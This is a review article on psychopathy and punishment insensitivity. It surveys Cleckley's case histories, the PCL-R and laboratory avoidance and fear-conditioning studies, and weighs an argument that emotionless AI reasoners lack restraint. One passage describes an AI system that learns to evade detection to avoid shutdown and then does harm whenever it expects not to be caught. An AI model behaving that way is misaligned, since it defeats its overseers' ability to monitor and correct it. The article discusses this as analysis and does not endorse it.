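# Psychopathy and punishment insensitivity as evidence on capability without restraint

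## What psychopathy is and the argument drawn from it about AI

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that combines shallow emotion, callousness and manipulation with impulsive, antisocial behaviour. *Cortical Structure in Relation to Empathy and Psychopathy in 800 Incarcerated Men* (Radecki, Maurer and colleagues, 2026) puts its prevalence at about 1.2 per cent of adults and up to 25 per cent of prisoners. People with marked psychopathy often talk sensibly about right and wrong and about where their behaviour will lead, but carry on with it anyway. Philosophers have used them as evidence on both sides of an old dispute over whether moral judgement rests on feeling or on reason. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used them as a warning about what a capable machine without feelings might do.

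### Where the idea comes from

At the start of the nineteenth century, the French physician Philippe Pinel described patients who had outbursts of reckless and violent behaviour although their minds seemed clear. He called the condition *manie sans délire* (insanity without delirium). According to Noba's *Psychopathy*, a textbook chapter from Florida State University, the German psychiatrist Julius Koch introduced the word "psychopathic" in 1888 to suggest a constitutional, inherited condition.

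The modern picture of psychopathy comes largely from Hervey Cleckley, an American psychiatrist whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) drew on case histories of hospital patients. His later encyclopedia article, *Psychopathic Personality*, gives two lists of traits that hardly seem to describe the same person. The first covers what an interviewer notices: charm, good intelligence, no delusions, an ability to make excellent life plans, and apparent loyalty to moral codes. Cleckley wrote of the typical patient, "His reasoning is excellent." The second list covers what emerges over months and years, including unreliability, absence of remorse, shallow emotions, antisocial acts with little motive, and "failure to learn by experience".

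One of these patients was a woman in her early twenties whom formal tests showed to be highly intelligent. She stole from her family and from shops, often taking things she had no use for, and ran up bills that put her father in serious financial trouble. Punishment did not change her behaviour. When her lies came to light, she usually admitted fault, promised convincingly to reform, behaved for a while and began again. After several relapses she still named her psychiatrist as a referee for her "high moral standards". The New Republic's *The Man Who Invented the "Psychopath"* quotes the mother of another patient, who thought her daughter did intend to stop but said she "doesn't mean it enough to matter".

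Cleckley's list includes a failure to learn from experience, which the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen summarizes as "a failure to learn from punishment" in a passage quoted in *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* (Yoon, 2024). The American Psychiatric Association's 1952 diagnostic manual included both, describing people "profiting neither from experience nor punishment". The two claims are different, because a man who loses job after job may still learn within minutes, in a laboratory, which button loses him money.

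Cleckley was also reporting clinical impressions of people who had come to hospital because their lives kept going wrong. People with the same traits who did learn from punishment were less likely to become his patients. To explain psychopathy, he compared it to semantic aphasia, a language disorder in which speech stays fluent and grammatical but the words have lost their meaning for the speaker. He proposed that people with psychopathy can show the outward signs of emotion but lack the experience behind them, though he added that objective evidence could not yet establish this.

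### How researchers measure it

The standard instrument is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the institutional file, and scores 20 items as 0, 1 or 2, for a total between 0 and 40. The usual research cut-off for psychopathy is 30. Most of the items fall into two groups, Factor 1 (interpersonal and affective traits) and Factor 2 (impulsive and antisocial lifestyle). Each factor divides into two facets. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study that used the German version of the checklist, describes them as follows.

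| Factor | Facet | Items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interpersonal | superficial charm; grandiosity; pathological lying; manipulation |
| 1 | Affective | lack of remorse or guilt; shallow affect; lack of empathy; failure to accept responsibility |
| 2 | Lifestyle | proneness to boredom; impulsivity; irresponsibility; parasitic lifestyle; no realistic long-term goals |
| 2 | Antisocial | poor behavioural control; early conduct problems; juvenile delinquency; revoked conditional release; varied offending |

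Two further items, on promiscuity and short marriages, count towards the total but belong to no facet. The four affective items can add at most 8 points, so a person could reach 32 without any of the emotional traits. That would be an extreme case, since the two factors tend to go together, but real "high psychopathy" groups are mixed too. Factor 1 scores ranged from 8 to the maximum of 16 among the 178 men in Radecki and colleagues' group. Raters do not always agree, either. *Predicting Institutional Violence*, a study of the checklist in a Mexican prison, cites agreement figures from everyday correctional practice that range from .45 to .92, where 1 would be perfect.

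Outside prisons, researchers mostly use questionnaires. The short Self-Report Psychopathy scale has 29 statements and measures the same four facets as the PCL-R. The longer Psychopathic Personality Inventory also measures "fearless dominance", a combination of social confidence, calm under stress and low fear. The PCL-R has no items for such good adjustment, so the two instruments identify somewhat different people as psychopathic. Questionnaires also rely on people to describe themselves honestly, although habitual lying is one of the traits being measured.

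The nearest equivalent of psychopathy in children and adolescents is callous-unemotional traits, which are low guilt, low empathy and shallow emotion. Parents or teachers often rate these traits. Noba reports that children who have both these traits and impulsive conduct problems tend to have average or above-average intelligence and little anxiety, and to learn less readily from punishment. Children with only the impulsive conduct problems tend to score below average on intelligence and to react strongly to stress.

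Psychopathy differs from antisocial personality disorder, an official American diagnosis based largely on conduct such as repeated lawbreaking, deceit, aggression and irresponsibility. Most people who reach the PCL-R cut-off for psychopathy would also qualify for that diagnosis, but *Monitoring the emotional facial reactions of individuals with antisocial personality disorder* points out that people with the disorder range from having no psychopathic traits to having the full condition.

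The more common view of psychopathy is that its traits vary by degree throughout the population, though some researchers have argued that it is a distinct natural category. Driessen, Diaconescu and colleagues (2025) adopt the common view in *Dissecting how psychopathic traits are linked to learning in different contexts*. On this view, the cut-off of 30 is a convention, and what counts as "high" depends on the sample. Most studies use either male prisoners or students and other young volunteers. Driessen and colleagues chose 86 people aged 18 to 35 from a pool of 1,519 recruited through local advertisements and a university's participant system. Their "upper quartile" is the top quarter of that pool, which is not comparable to a prisoner with a score of 32. Women are studied less often, and Ramos, Lomba and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Processing in Incarcerated Men and Women*, note doubts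 about how well a concept derived from men fits them.

Prison samples also include only people who were caught. Cleckley's case histories included professors, doctors and businessmen. Psychologists now use "successful" psychopathy for people who have the traits without the criminal record or the ruined career, and "subclinical" psychopathy for people whose traits are raised but fall short of the cut-off. Yoon recounts the case of James Fallon, a neuroscientist who recognised a psychopathic pattern in a scan of his own brain and credits his peaceful life to a caring upbringing. One self-described case proves little, but studies of prisoners alone cannot show how many people with the same emotional traits avoid punishment.

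### Punishment, avoidance and effect sizes

In the psychology of learning, punishment is strictly a consequence, such as a shock or a fine, that makes the act it follows less frequent. Experimenters use the word more loosely for any unpleasant outcome they attach to a response, whether or not it reduces the response. Punishment insensitivity then means that a person continues an act at the usual rate although it brings bad outcomes. The term describes the behaviour without specifying its cause. The person may have missed the connection between the act and the outcome, or may have seen it and thought the gain outweighed the harm.

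Passive avoidance means preventing harm by holding back, as a cook does by leaving a hot pan alone, while active avoidance requires acting, such as turning down the heat before the oil catches fire. A passive avoidance error is responding when one should hold back, and many laboratory studies of psychopathy have counted these errors since David Lykken's first experiment in 1957.

Psychologists also distinguish two kinds of learning about harm. In classical, or Pavlovian, conditioning, a person learns that a signal predicts harm. For example, a patient learns to tense at the sight of a needle because an injection follows, whatever the patient does. In instrumental learning, a person learns that their own act causes harm, as when touching a hot pan burns them. Both kinds require learning a contingency, the actual relation between a signal or an act and the outcome that follows. A person could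 be slow at one kind and normal at the other.

Affect means emotional states that feel good or bad, together with the bodily responses that accompany them, such as a racing heart or sweating palms. Affective deterrence means being held back by an unpleasant feeling about the consequences. This is different from merely knowing the consequences, which Cleckley's patients did.

Much of the research reports the correlation *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two measurements go together. The heights of fathers and their grown sons correlate at about 0.5. Squaring this gives 0.25, so fathers' heights account for about a quarter of the variation in sons' heights. The two PCL-R factors also correlate at about 0.5, so a man's score on one predicts his score on the other about as well as his father's height predicts his own.

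The second statistic, *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread within a group. Men are taller than women by a *d* of nearly 2, so a man picked at random is taller than a woman picked at random about nine times in ten. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Radecki and colleagues found a mean IQ of 100.0 in their high-psychopathy group and 98.6 in their low one. That is a *d* of 0.11, so a man from the first group would outscore a man from the second about 53 times in 100. Effects of that size are common in this field. *Psychophysiological Investigation of Psychopathy* (2026) reviews a pooled analysis of 16 studies that found a *d* of 0.10 for the link between psychopathy and a weaker brain response to one's own mistakes. Even at 0.8 the two groups overlap heavily, so "people with psychopathy learn less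 from punishment" can be true on average even if many of them learn as well as other people.

### The argument about AI

The lesson that writers on AI have drawn from psychopathy can be set out in six steps.

1. People with psychopathy reason normally.
2. The prospect of bad consequences deters them only weakly.
3. The cause of this weak deterrence is weak affect.
4. So reasoning without affect does not restrain.
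5. AI systems reason without affect.
6. So a capable AI system needs an affect-like mechanism: a part that does some of the work affect does in people, whether or not the system feels anything.

Cleckley supplied the first two steps almost word for word, and the third as a hypothesis. Hare made the third testable in the 1960s, when he proposed that signals of threat don't produce in psychopaths the anticipatory fear that normally stops people from doing something they would be punished for. The fourth step generalizes from one group of people with weak emotions to any reasoner with none.

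Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, makes that argument without qualification. Stewart holds that people know murder is wrong because of how they feel when they think about the victim, and that an ethical system not based on such feeling can reverse itself as soon as a calculation favours something else. Stewart compares AI's displays of sympathy with those of a human psychopath and concludes that artificial systems will always be "one processing cycle away from potentially becoming psychopathic". *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) states the fifth premise more cautiously. It says that current systems have emotion-related skills, such as adjusting their tone to a distressed user, but lack subjective feeling.

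The writers disagree on the sixth step. Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article from the University of Southern California, describes a proposal by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio to give AI systems internal variables that represent their own "health". The system would try to keep these variables in balance, and undesirable actions would disturb that balance. Stewart argues that only a biologically grown nervous system can feel, and concludes that humans must not hand leadership to machines.

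The argument tends to conflate responding to consequences for oneself, caring about harm to others, and keeping to a rule when no penalty is likely. A driver can do one of these without the others. A driver who slows down for speed cameras may speed past a school if the camera there is broken. Another who slows near the school because a child might run out may still collect fines on the motorway. A third who keeps to the limit at night on an empty road with no camera may have no particular feeling about the matter, only a settled habit or a belief that one should keep the law.

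In AI safety, restraint means not doing a harmful act that one could do and would gain from, even when no penalty is likely. Cleckley's evidence bears most directly on consequences for oneself, since his patients kept wrecking their own lives, whereas Stewart writes mainly about concern for others. Crable says that human "sociopaths" feel little or no concern for other people's pain but do fear repercussions for themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the second premise if "bad consequences" there means consequences for the person who acts. Crable adds that threatening an AI system with shutdown for breaking moral rules might only give it a reason to evade detection. A system that learned to evade detection would be responding very well to consequences for itself, but would still do the harm whenever it expected not to be caught.

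## Experiments on learning to avoid punishment

Cleckley's case histories could not show whether his patients had failed to learn the consequences of their acts or had learned them and carried on regardless. From the 1950s onwards, psychologists studied this question in laboratory experiments, where they could control the rewards and penalties.

### Shocks in a maze

David Lykken ran the first of these experiments for his doctorate and published it in 1957. He built a "mental maze" of 20 steps out of pinball-machine parts, according to the Society for Psychophysiological Research's *SPR Award, 1998* (1998). At each step the participant chose among four levers. One was correct and led to the next step, while the other three were wrong, and one of them also gave an electric shock.

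Participants knew that they had to learn the right sequence of levers. Avoiding the shocks did not speed their progress, because every wrong lever delayed them equally. Someone who ignored the shocks would spread their mistakes evenly across the three wrong levers, so about one mistake in three would bring a shock. Someone who learned from the shocks would make a growing share of their mistakes on the two wrong levers that gave no shock.

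Lykken compared people with "primary" psychopathy, who fitted Cleckley's description and had little anxiety, with a more anxious "neurotic" group and with people who did not have psychopathy. Johnson (1989) reports in *Partial Helplessness Conditioning as a Possible Etiological Factor in Psychopathy*, a dissertation that reviews the early experiments, that all three groups learned the sequence equally well. But the primary group was worse than the others at avoiding the shocks. Slow learning in general could not explain this difference, which Lykken attributed to a lack of fear.

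*Approach and Avoidance Motivation in Psychopathic Criminal Offenders During Passive Avoidance* (Arnett, Smith and Newman, 1997) points out that Lykken's comparison group did not come from prison. This matters because prisoners may be poor at holding back with or without psychopathy. Stanley Schachter and Bibb Latané repeated the experiment in 1964 with prisoners in both groups. Johnson counts their study as a successful replication, but Arnett and colleagues note that it relied on changes within each group and reported no significant difference between the groups in avoidance errors.

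Schachter and Latané also found that an injection of adrenaline removed the psychopathic prisoners' difficulty in learning to avoid punishment. In 1975 Chesno and Kilmann got a similar improvement by playing loud white noise (90 decibels) during an avoidance task. Both treatments should raise bodily arousal, though Johnson warns that neither study checked this well enough to support a firm interpretation.

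In 1970 Schmauk tested whether the kind of punishment mattered. He used a modified version of the maze with three penalties: a shock, the experimenter saying "wrong", or the loss of a quarter. Prisoners with low-anxiety psychopathy were worse than the comparison men at avoiding shock and disapproval, but about as good at avoiding the loss of money. Schmauk also measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating and so indicates arousal. It rose less before a risky choice in the psychopathic men than in the comparison men when the penalty was shock or disapproval, but not when it was the loss of money.

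A general inability to learn from punishment would also have appeared when the punishment was losing money. Schmauk's result also makes the findings with shock harder to interpret. Johnson cites a 1970 experiment in which psychopathic men tolerated stronger shocks than other men did when offered incentives. If shocks bothered them less, they may have known which lever gave a shock and not tried to avoid it, so the number of shocks a man takes doesn't show whether he failed to learn or didn't mind.

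In *Autonomic Responsivity During Passive Avoidance in Incarcerated Psychopaths*, Arnett, Howland and colleagues (1993) point out two weaknesses in Schmauk's study: he identified psychopathy with a questionnaire of doubtful validity among offenders, and his comparison men, like Lykken's, were not prisoners.

### When there is something to gain

Solomon (1964) describes the classic animal version of passive avoidance. A hungry rat first learns to run down an alley to a box of food. The experimenter then removes the food and adds shocks, and the rat soon stays at the start of the alley, where it no longer has any reward to run for. Later experimenters kept the reward in place alongside the punishment, which is closer to the situation of a thief, who usually has something to gain.

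In 1978, Siegel ran an experiment with ten packs of cards. A face card won the player a poker chip, which he could exchange for money, and a number card lost him one. The packs held different proportions of the two, and the player could turn over as many cards as he liked before moving to the next pack. Johnson reports that offenders with primary psychopathy kept turning cards for longer than the other groups when 40 to 70 per cent of a pack was number cards. The groups behaved alike at 10, 20 and 30 per cent, and also at 100 per cent, when the psychopathic men gave up the pack as readily as the others.

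Joseph Newman, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, centred his research on this mixture of reward and punishment. In 1985 Newman, Widom and Nathan reported three experiments in which the avoidance problem was clearest when people had to hold back a response that had been earning them rewards.

Newman's main tool was the go/no-go passive avoidance task. In the version that Arnett, Howland and colleagues used, a man sits at a screen with one button and a pile of ten poker chips, each worth 10 cents. Three-digit numbers appear one at a time, for three seconds each. If he presses the button for a "good" number, he hears a high tone, sees "CORRECT!" and gains a chip. If he presses it for a "bad" one, he hears a low tone, sees "WRONG!" and loses a chip. If he does not press, nothing happens. There are four good numbers and four bad ones, with no rule to tell them apart, and each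 appears eight times. He has to press at least once for each number to learn whether it is good or bad, and then remember the result. Pressing for a bad number is called a passive avoidance error, and failing to press for a good one is called an omission error.

Newman and Kosson (1986), in *Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders*, gave a passive avoidance task to 60 white male prisoners grouped by their scores on an earlier version of Hare's checklist. They ran the task under two sets of rules.

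| Number | Response | Reward and punishment compete | Punishment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | press | wins money | loses nothing |
| Good | hold back | wins nothing | loses money |
| Bad | press (passive avoidance error) | loses money | loses money |
| Bad | hold back | loses nothing | loses nothing |

The rules for bad numbers were the same in both conditions, but prisoners pressed good numbers to win money in the first and to avoid losing it in the second. When reward and punishment competed, the psychopathic prisoners made more passive avoidance errors than the others (*p* < .05, meaning a difference this large would occur by chance less than one time in twenty if the groups were really alike). When avoiding loss was the only goal, they did as well as the other prisoners.

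A small study can easily miss a real difference, so a significant difference under only one set of rules does not by itself prove that the rules mattered. But Arnett, Smith and Newman note that under the punishment-only rules the psychopathic men tended, if anything, to avoid the bad numbers better, which one would not expect if the study had merely missed a deficit.

Twelve years later, Newman and William Schmitt repeated the task with two-digit numbers in *Passive avoidance in psychopathic offenders* (1998), and psychopathic prisoners again performed differently from other male prisoners. Their version encourages pressing, because a participant who holds back gets no feedback about the number.

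### A five-second pause

A man can also fail to stop because he has not adjusted to worsening odds. Newman, Patterson and Kosson tested this in 1987 with a single pack of cards in which the odds of winning gradually fell. *A Feedback-Response Pause Normalises Response Perseveration Deficits in Pathological Gamblers* (Thompson and Corr, 2013) describes the experiment and the very similar computer game Thompson and Corr based on it.

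In their game, the player starts with $100 and can stop whenever he likes. A picture card wins $10 and a number card loses $10. Nine of the first ten cards win, then eight of the next ten, and so on down to none of the last ten. After 40 cards he has had 30 wins and 10 losses. The next ten cards bring five wins and five losses, and after that he loses more often than he wins. If he plays all 100 cards, he finishes with 45 wins and 55 losses and has no money left.

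The 1987 study compared prisoners with and without psychopathy under three conditions. When the prisoners saw only the result of each card, those with psychopathy played more cards and lost more money than the others. Adding a display of their results so far made little difference. When the experimenters also made everyone wait five seconds before the next card, the two groups no longer differed. The prisoners without psychopathy also played fewer cards and won more money with the display and the wait than when they saw only the result of each card.

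The psychopathic men could evidently use information about their losses, since they quit at a better point when they had to wait. Lack of information does not explain why they played too long without the wait, because the display gave them the same running record. Newman and his colleagues argued that people absorbed in pursuing a reward may not pause to learn from a loss. This argument is the basis of the attention theory of psychopathy, which competes with Lykken's fear-based explanation.

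The experiment did not test the pause without the display. Thompson and Corr tested the pause alone with 42 problem gamblers from a betting shop in Swansea and 39 people from the general public. The gamblers won less than the comparison group in the ordinary game, but a five-second wait removed the difference. The prize money was imaginary, and nearly all the gamblers were men, while half the comparison group were women. Even so, the pause seems to help people who keep playing for reasons unrelated to psychopathy. A wait also makes a game duller, so some players may stop sooner out of boredom, regardless of what they have learned about the odds.

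### The size of the penalty

In most of these tasks, every mistake carried the same penalty. The neuroscientist James Blair and colleagues varied the penalty in *Passive avoidance learning in individuals with psychopathy* (2004). They gave 19 men with psychopathy and 21 comparison men a go/no-go task in which each good number won a fixed 1, 700, 1,400 or 2,000 points, and each bad number lost one of the same amounts. A player who cares about his score should be more careful to avoid a number that loses 2,000 points than one that loses a single point.

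The psychopathic men made more passive avoidance errors overall. Their performance varied with the size of the reward, as the comparison men's did, but they were no better at avoiding the numbers with the largest punishments than those with the smallest. This pattern is stronger evidence of a weakness specific to punishment than the total number of errors, because a man who was careless or pressed the button too readily would have no reason to adjust to rewards but not to punishments.

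A later study, *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders* (De Brito, Viding and colleagues, 2013), did not reproduce that contrast. It used the same task with 17 violent offenders who had psychopathy (PCL-R cut-off of 25), 28 who had antisocial personality disorder without psychopathy, and 21 men with no criminal record. The difference in errors among the three groups fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = .06), and the size of the penalty had no detectable effect. The two groups of offenders performed alike. If that is right, poor avoidance on this task may be associated with a long history of violence and antisocial conduct, and the emotional traits that distinguish psychopathy may contribute little.

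### Studies that found no deficit

Arnett, Howland and colleagues ran their go/no-go task with 63 white male prisoners, 31 of whom scored at least 30 on the PCL-R. They left 8 to 14 seconds after each response so they could record heart rate and skin conductance. The psychopathic men avoided the bad numbers as well as the other prisoners did. They showed fewer skin responses after a loss, but the difference was only marginally significant. If the difference is real, the psychopathic men learned from punishment despite a weaker bodily reaction to it. The long gaps may have helped them in the same way as the five-second wait in the card game.

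Arnett, Smith and Newman then tried a faster task with two further groups of prisoners. The men earned 5 cents for every five quick presses of green-lit buttons arranged in a ring. After a minute a red warning light came on, and from then on some of the green lights turned red just as the man reached for them. Pressing a red one cost him 25 cents. Low-anxiety psychopathic men averaged 3.8 of these errors out of a possible 20, and low-anxiety comparison men averaged 4.8. The difference was not significant, although the researchers had predicted that the psychopathic men would make more errors. The psychopathic men sped up after the warning, especially the first time, when the others slowed down, but they did not lose more money as a result.

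In their second study, the men began with $7 and pressed quickly to avoid losing it. This time low-anxiety psychopathic men made significantly fewer errors than low-anxiety comparison men (5.2 against 7.8), a medium-sized effect (*d* of about 0.6) in the opposite direction from the prediction. The comparison men had higher estimated IQs, so ability cannot easily explain their extra errors.

Arnett and colleagues concluded that psychopathic prisoners avoid punishment worse than other prisoners only under three conditions. The person must already be working for a reward when the punishment starts, must have to hold back soon after a warning or a loss, and must have a good deal to learn from each mistake. Newman and Kosson's task meets the last condition because every loss identified another bad number. The task with coloured lights does not, because anyone can see that a light is red without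 having to learn it from a loss. Arnett and colleagues proposed these conditions after failing to find the effect they had predicted, so the conditions are a hypothesis for new experiments to test.

The deficit did not appear in women either. In *Emotion facilitation and passive avoidance learning in psychopathic female offenders*, Vitale, MacCoon and Newman (2011) gave Newman and Schmitt's task to white women in a Wisconsin prison. Those with psychopathy made no more passive avoidance errors than the others. Vitale and Newman had given women the card game with worsening odds in 2001, and the psychopathic women played no longer than the rest. In a 2005 study of adolescents, boys with high psychopathy ratings had trouble with passive avoidance, but girls with high ratings did not.

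One possible reason is that the checklist measures something slightly different in women. Few women reach the cut-off of 30, and Vitale and colleagues used 24 in their main analysis. They also note that several items depend on a long criminal history, which is less common among women. Another is that women with the same traits do not have the same difficulty holding back.

The evidence on sex differences is mixed. Epstein, Poythress and Brandon (2006), in *The Self-Report Psychopathy Scale and Passive Avoidance Learning*, studied male and female offenders who were not in institutions. Those who rated themselves as more psychopathic made more passive avoidance errors, and the researchers found no effect of gender. But intelligence confounded the link between psychopathy and errors, so differences in intelligence may explain part of it.

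Small samples make this kind of inconsistency likely. If psychopathy worsens avoidance by a medium amount (*d* = 0.5), a study comparing 19 people with 21, as Blair's did, would find a significant difference only about one time in three. Studies that did find one would tend to overestimate the effect. Researchers often split their groups further by anxiety, which left Arnett and colleagues with only 13 low-anxiety psychopathic men in their first experiment with the lights.

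The stakes were small too. In the go/no-go task with 10-cent chips, a man who pressed at every number would finish with the dollar he started with, $2.80 less than if he had remembered every number after seeing it once. He lost that money in small amounts, a few seconds after each mistake. A prison sentence is a much larger penalty, and it usually comes long after the crime, if it comes at all. A man may do badly in the task partly because he doesn't care about 10 cents, and doing well does not show that the risk of prison would deter him.

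### A deficit that depends on conditions

Later papers often describe these findings in general terms. K. S. Blair and colleagues (2006) write that people with psychopathy are impaired at learning about stimuli associated with punishment, and cite the 2004 result as support. Vitale and colleagues list Arnett, Smith and Newman's paper among the demonstrations of poor passive avoidance in men, although neither study in that paper found it. Someone who read only these summaries would think the deficit is broader and more reliable than the experiments have shown.

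Schmauk's prisoners with psychopathy learned to avoid losing quarters, and Newman and Kosson's did as well as other prisoners when the task involved only losses. If people with psychopathy were generally insensitive to punishment, they should do badly whenever a task involves penalties. The benefit of the five-second wait is especially hard to reconcile with a general insensitivity, since waiting should not help someone unaffected by losses. Blair's finding about the size of the penalty is the best evidence for a general insensitivity, but it would be stronger if De Brito and colleagues had found the same thing.

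The second step of the argument about AI, that the prospect of bad consequences only weakly deters people with psychopathy, is therefore too broad a description of how they learn. On average, psychopathic men in prison have more trouble than other prisoners avoiding punishment when they are already pursuing a reward, the same kind of act is sometimes rewarded and sometimes punished, and nothing makes them pause to take in a loss. These conditions are common outside the laboratory. Johnson remarks that antisocial acts probably bring rewards at least as often as punishment, so a man could learn normally from a penalty that always follows an act and still go on stealing.

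## Weak fear and narrow attention as explanations

Psychologists have two long-standing explanations for why people with psychopathy have trouble avoiding punishment. David Lykken, who built the mental maze, thought they feel too little fear to be deterred by the prospect of harm. Joseph Newman thought they can feel fear as other people do, but don't notice threats while they are pursuing something else. Either problem could lead to the same failure to avoid punishment, so observing that failure isn't enough to tell which one caused it.

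### Too little fear

Lykken believed that psychopathy begins with temperament, and that psychopathic people have a "below average endowment of innate fearfulness" (quoted in Hamilton, Hiatt Racer and Newman, 2015, *Impaired Integration in Psychopathy*). Parents often rely on punishment to teach children how to behave, so a child who hardly fears it is harder to bring up. That child may become an adult who barely fears prison, especially when there is something to gain.

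*What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* (Marsh, 2013) makes the fullest case for the weak-fear explanation, starting from the idea that penalties deter people through fear. Marsh also argues that the deficit is fairly specific to fear. People with psychopathy get angry at least as readily as others, and the prospect of a reward seems to excite them just as much.

Marsh retells Robert Hare's interview with a bank robber who said he didn't really understand what other people meant by "fear". The robber had noticed that bank tellers shook and that one had vomited on the money. When Hare asked how he would feel with a gun pointed at him, he listed things he would do, such as handing over the money or trying to get away. He knew what a pounding heart felt like, but from sex and fights rather than fear.

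Such accounts depend on how well people notice and describe their feelings, so most researchers measure bodily responses. One method is to warn a person that a shock is coming and record how much they sweat while they wait. Another uses the startle reflex. People blink at a sudden loud noise, and they blink harder when they are expecting harm. Electrodes near the eye record this increase, which researchers call fear-potentiated startle.

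Fear conditioning tests whether a person can learn such reactions by association. An experimenter might show two neutral pictures and follow only one of them with something painful. After a few repetitions, most people sweat or startle more at the picture that predicts pain. Lykken's 1957 study included a test of this kind, in which a buzzer signaled a shock, and the psychopathic participants sweated less in anticipation.

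Birbaumer and colleagues ran a later version inside a brain scanner (*Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy*, 2005). They compared ten male offenders with psychopathy, who were awaiting trial or on parole, with ten healthy men of similar age and education. The pictures were neutral faces, and the pain came from pressure. The healthy men came to sweat more at the face that predicted pain, and they also changed their ratings of how pleasant the faces were. The psychopathic men showed neither change. They also had no significant activity in a brain circuit that responded in the healthy men. This circuit includes the amygdala, which helps to detect threats. But their ratings of which face went with the pain were normal.

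These men learned the contingency without acquiring the bodily alarm that usually comes with it, which is close to what Cleckley described in his patients. This is some of the best evidence for the third step of the argument about AI, that deterrence is weak because affect is weak. But the study included only twenty people. The comparison men were also not offenders, so drug use, head injuries or years of violence could have produced some of the difference.

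In *Fear conditioning in psychopaths* (2012), another eleven psychopathic offenders also failed to show conditioned sweating or startle, this time with a painful electric stimulus. The comparison group was again healthy men, a weakness that *Deficient fear conditioning in psychopathy as a function of interpersonal and affective disturbances* partly avoids by comparing highly psychopathic offenders with one another. Those with the highest scores had the weakest conditioned sweating, and the affective traits accounted for most of this. Yet the men with the weakest bodily reactions rated the face that predicted pain more negatively than the other face. The researchers suggested that these men might have been mimicking a normal response, which is one reason to be wary of what people say in such studies.

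By contrast, Schultz, Balderston and colleagues (2016), in *Psychopaths Show Enhanced Amygdala Activation during Fear Conditioning*, compared 19 psychopathic men with 31 other men from the same Wisconsin prison. Each man saw two abstract images, one of which always ended with a shock. The shock was set at a level he called painful but tolerable, so differences in pain tolerance could not easily explain the results. The psychopathic men's sweating differed between the two images about as much as the other men's did, and their left amygdala response differed more.

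Schultz and colleagues also divided the psychopathic men by anxiety. The ten with low anxiety were closest to the people Lykken had in mind, so they should have shown the least fear. Instead, they tended to sweat more at the dangerous image than the nine with high anxiety, though the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .068).

### Bodily alarm and the feeling of fear

Single studies of this size are bound to disagree, so pooled analyses are a better guide. *Psychopaths feel fear but see no danger* (Medical Xpress, 2016) describes a review of the evidence by Sylco Hoppenbrouwers, Erik Bulten and Inti Brazil. Researchers had been using the word "fear" for both the automatic detection of a threat, along with the body's response to it, and the conscious experience of being afraid. The reviewers separated the two. They found that people with psychopathy have trouble with the automatic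 part, but found little evidence that the conscious experience is weaker.

Hare's bank robber seems to be a counterexample, as do the adolescents with psychopathic traits in a study Marsh describes. These adolescents said they felt fear less often and less intensely than other adolescents did, and two said they had never felt it. But people who rarely notice danger would also have few occasions to be frightened, so their reports do not show that they would feel less fear if they did notice it.

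In *Impaired processing of threat in psychopathy*, Kozhuharova, Dickson and colleagues (2019) pooled studies of male offenders to find out which psychopathic traits go with weak bodily reactions. The studies measured responses such as sweating, startle or brain activity. Twelve studies with 1,112 participants had usable results for Factor 1, the interpersonal and affective traits, and nine with 801 participants had them for Factor 2, the impulsive and antisocial traits.

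Another meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), from 2025, covered emotional responses more broadly. It included eight studies in which researchers assessed psychopathy with both a clinical rating and a questionnaire. The tasks included recognising emotions in faces, gambling, and rating pictures that predicted something unpleasant. In the table, a negative correlation means that people with higher psychopathy scores responded less.

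| Psychopathy score | Bodily reactions to threat (2019) | Emotional tasks and ratings (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | −0.22 | 0.02 |
| Factor 2 | −0.005 | −0.03 |
| Total | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Only the correlation of −0.22 differs reliably from zero, and it means that interpersonal and affective traits account for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in how strongly offenders' bodies react to threat. The unadjusted relationship may be weaker, because some of the figures that Kozhuharova and colleagues pooled came from analyses that had adjusted for other variables, and they note that adjusting for Factor 2 tends to strengthen the link with Factor 1.

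Most experiments sort people by their total score. Since that score lacks this link, groups chosen this way may differ little in the traits that go with weak reactions to threat. This could be one reason fear conditioning fails in some studies and succeeds in others.

The 2025 result is compatible with the 2019 one because the 2025 analysis excluded skin conductance, startle and brain scans. A man can recognise a frightened face in a photograph, or say that a picture is unpleasant, without sweating. Together, the two analyses fit the distinction that Hoppenbrouwers and his colleagues drew. Still, the studies in the 2025 analysis varied widely, and its researchers concluded that the link between psychopathy and weak emotion may be less robust than most theories assume.

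Studies outside prisons are no more consistent. Buckels, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy*, found that unpleasant images boosted the startle reflex less in ordinary people with more psychopathic traits. But these people also startled less when the images were pleasant or neutral, so part of their apparent low fear may be a weaker startle in general. Dickison, Neo and colleagues (2026), in *A four-factor model of psychopathy assessed via neural reinforcement sensitivity theory*, tested 231 people in Dunedin, New Zealand, recruited through advertisements aimed at impulsive, charming or manipulative people and those with criminal convictions. Psychopathic traits showed the expected links with questionnaire measures of anxiety and fear, but not with electrical recordings of the brain's responses to conflict and bad outcomes.

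Some people may also notice danger and enjoy it. In *Physiological reactivity in response to a fear-induced virtual reality experience*, people with high Factor 1 scores showed little bodily change during a frightening simulation and felt happier afterwards. *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal of fear-evoking stimuli indicating fear enjoyment* (2025) develops this idea. Threats would deter such people poorly even if their fear response worked, because the fear would be part of the attraction.

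### Attention held elsewhere

Newman's explanation grew out of the finding that psychopathic prisoners avoid punishment normally in some versions of a task and badly in others. He and Ethan Gorenstein proposed in 1980 that psychopathic people have difficulty with response modulation, which means briefly shifting attention from a goal they are pursuing to information that should change what they are doing. Someone about to take a wallet from an open bag might glance up and see a camera, or remember what happened last time. On this account, a person with psychopathy is less likely to make that shift, so the camera or the memory is less likely to affect what he does.

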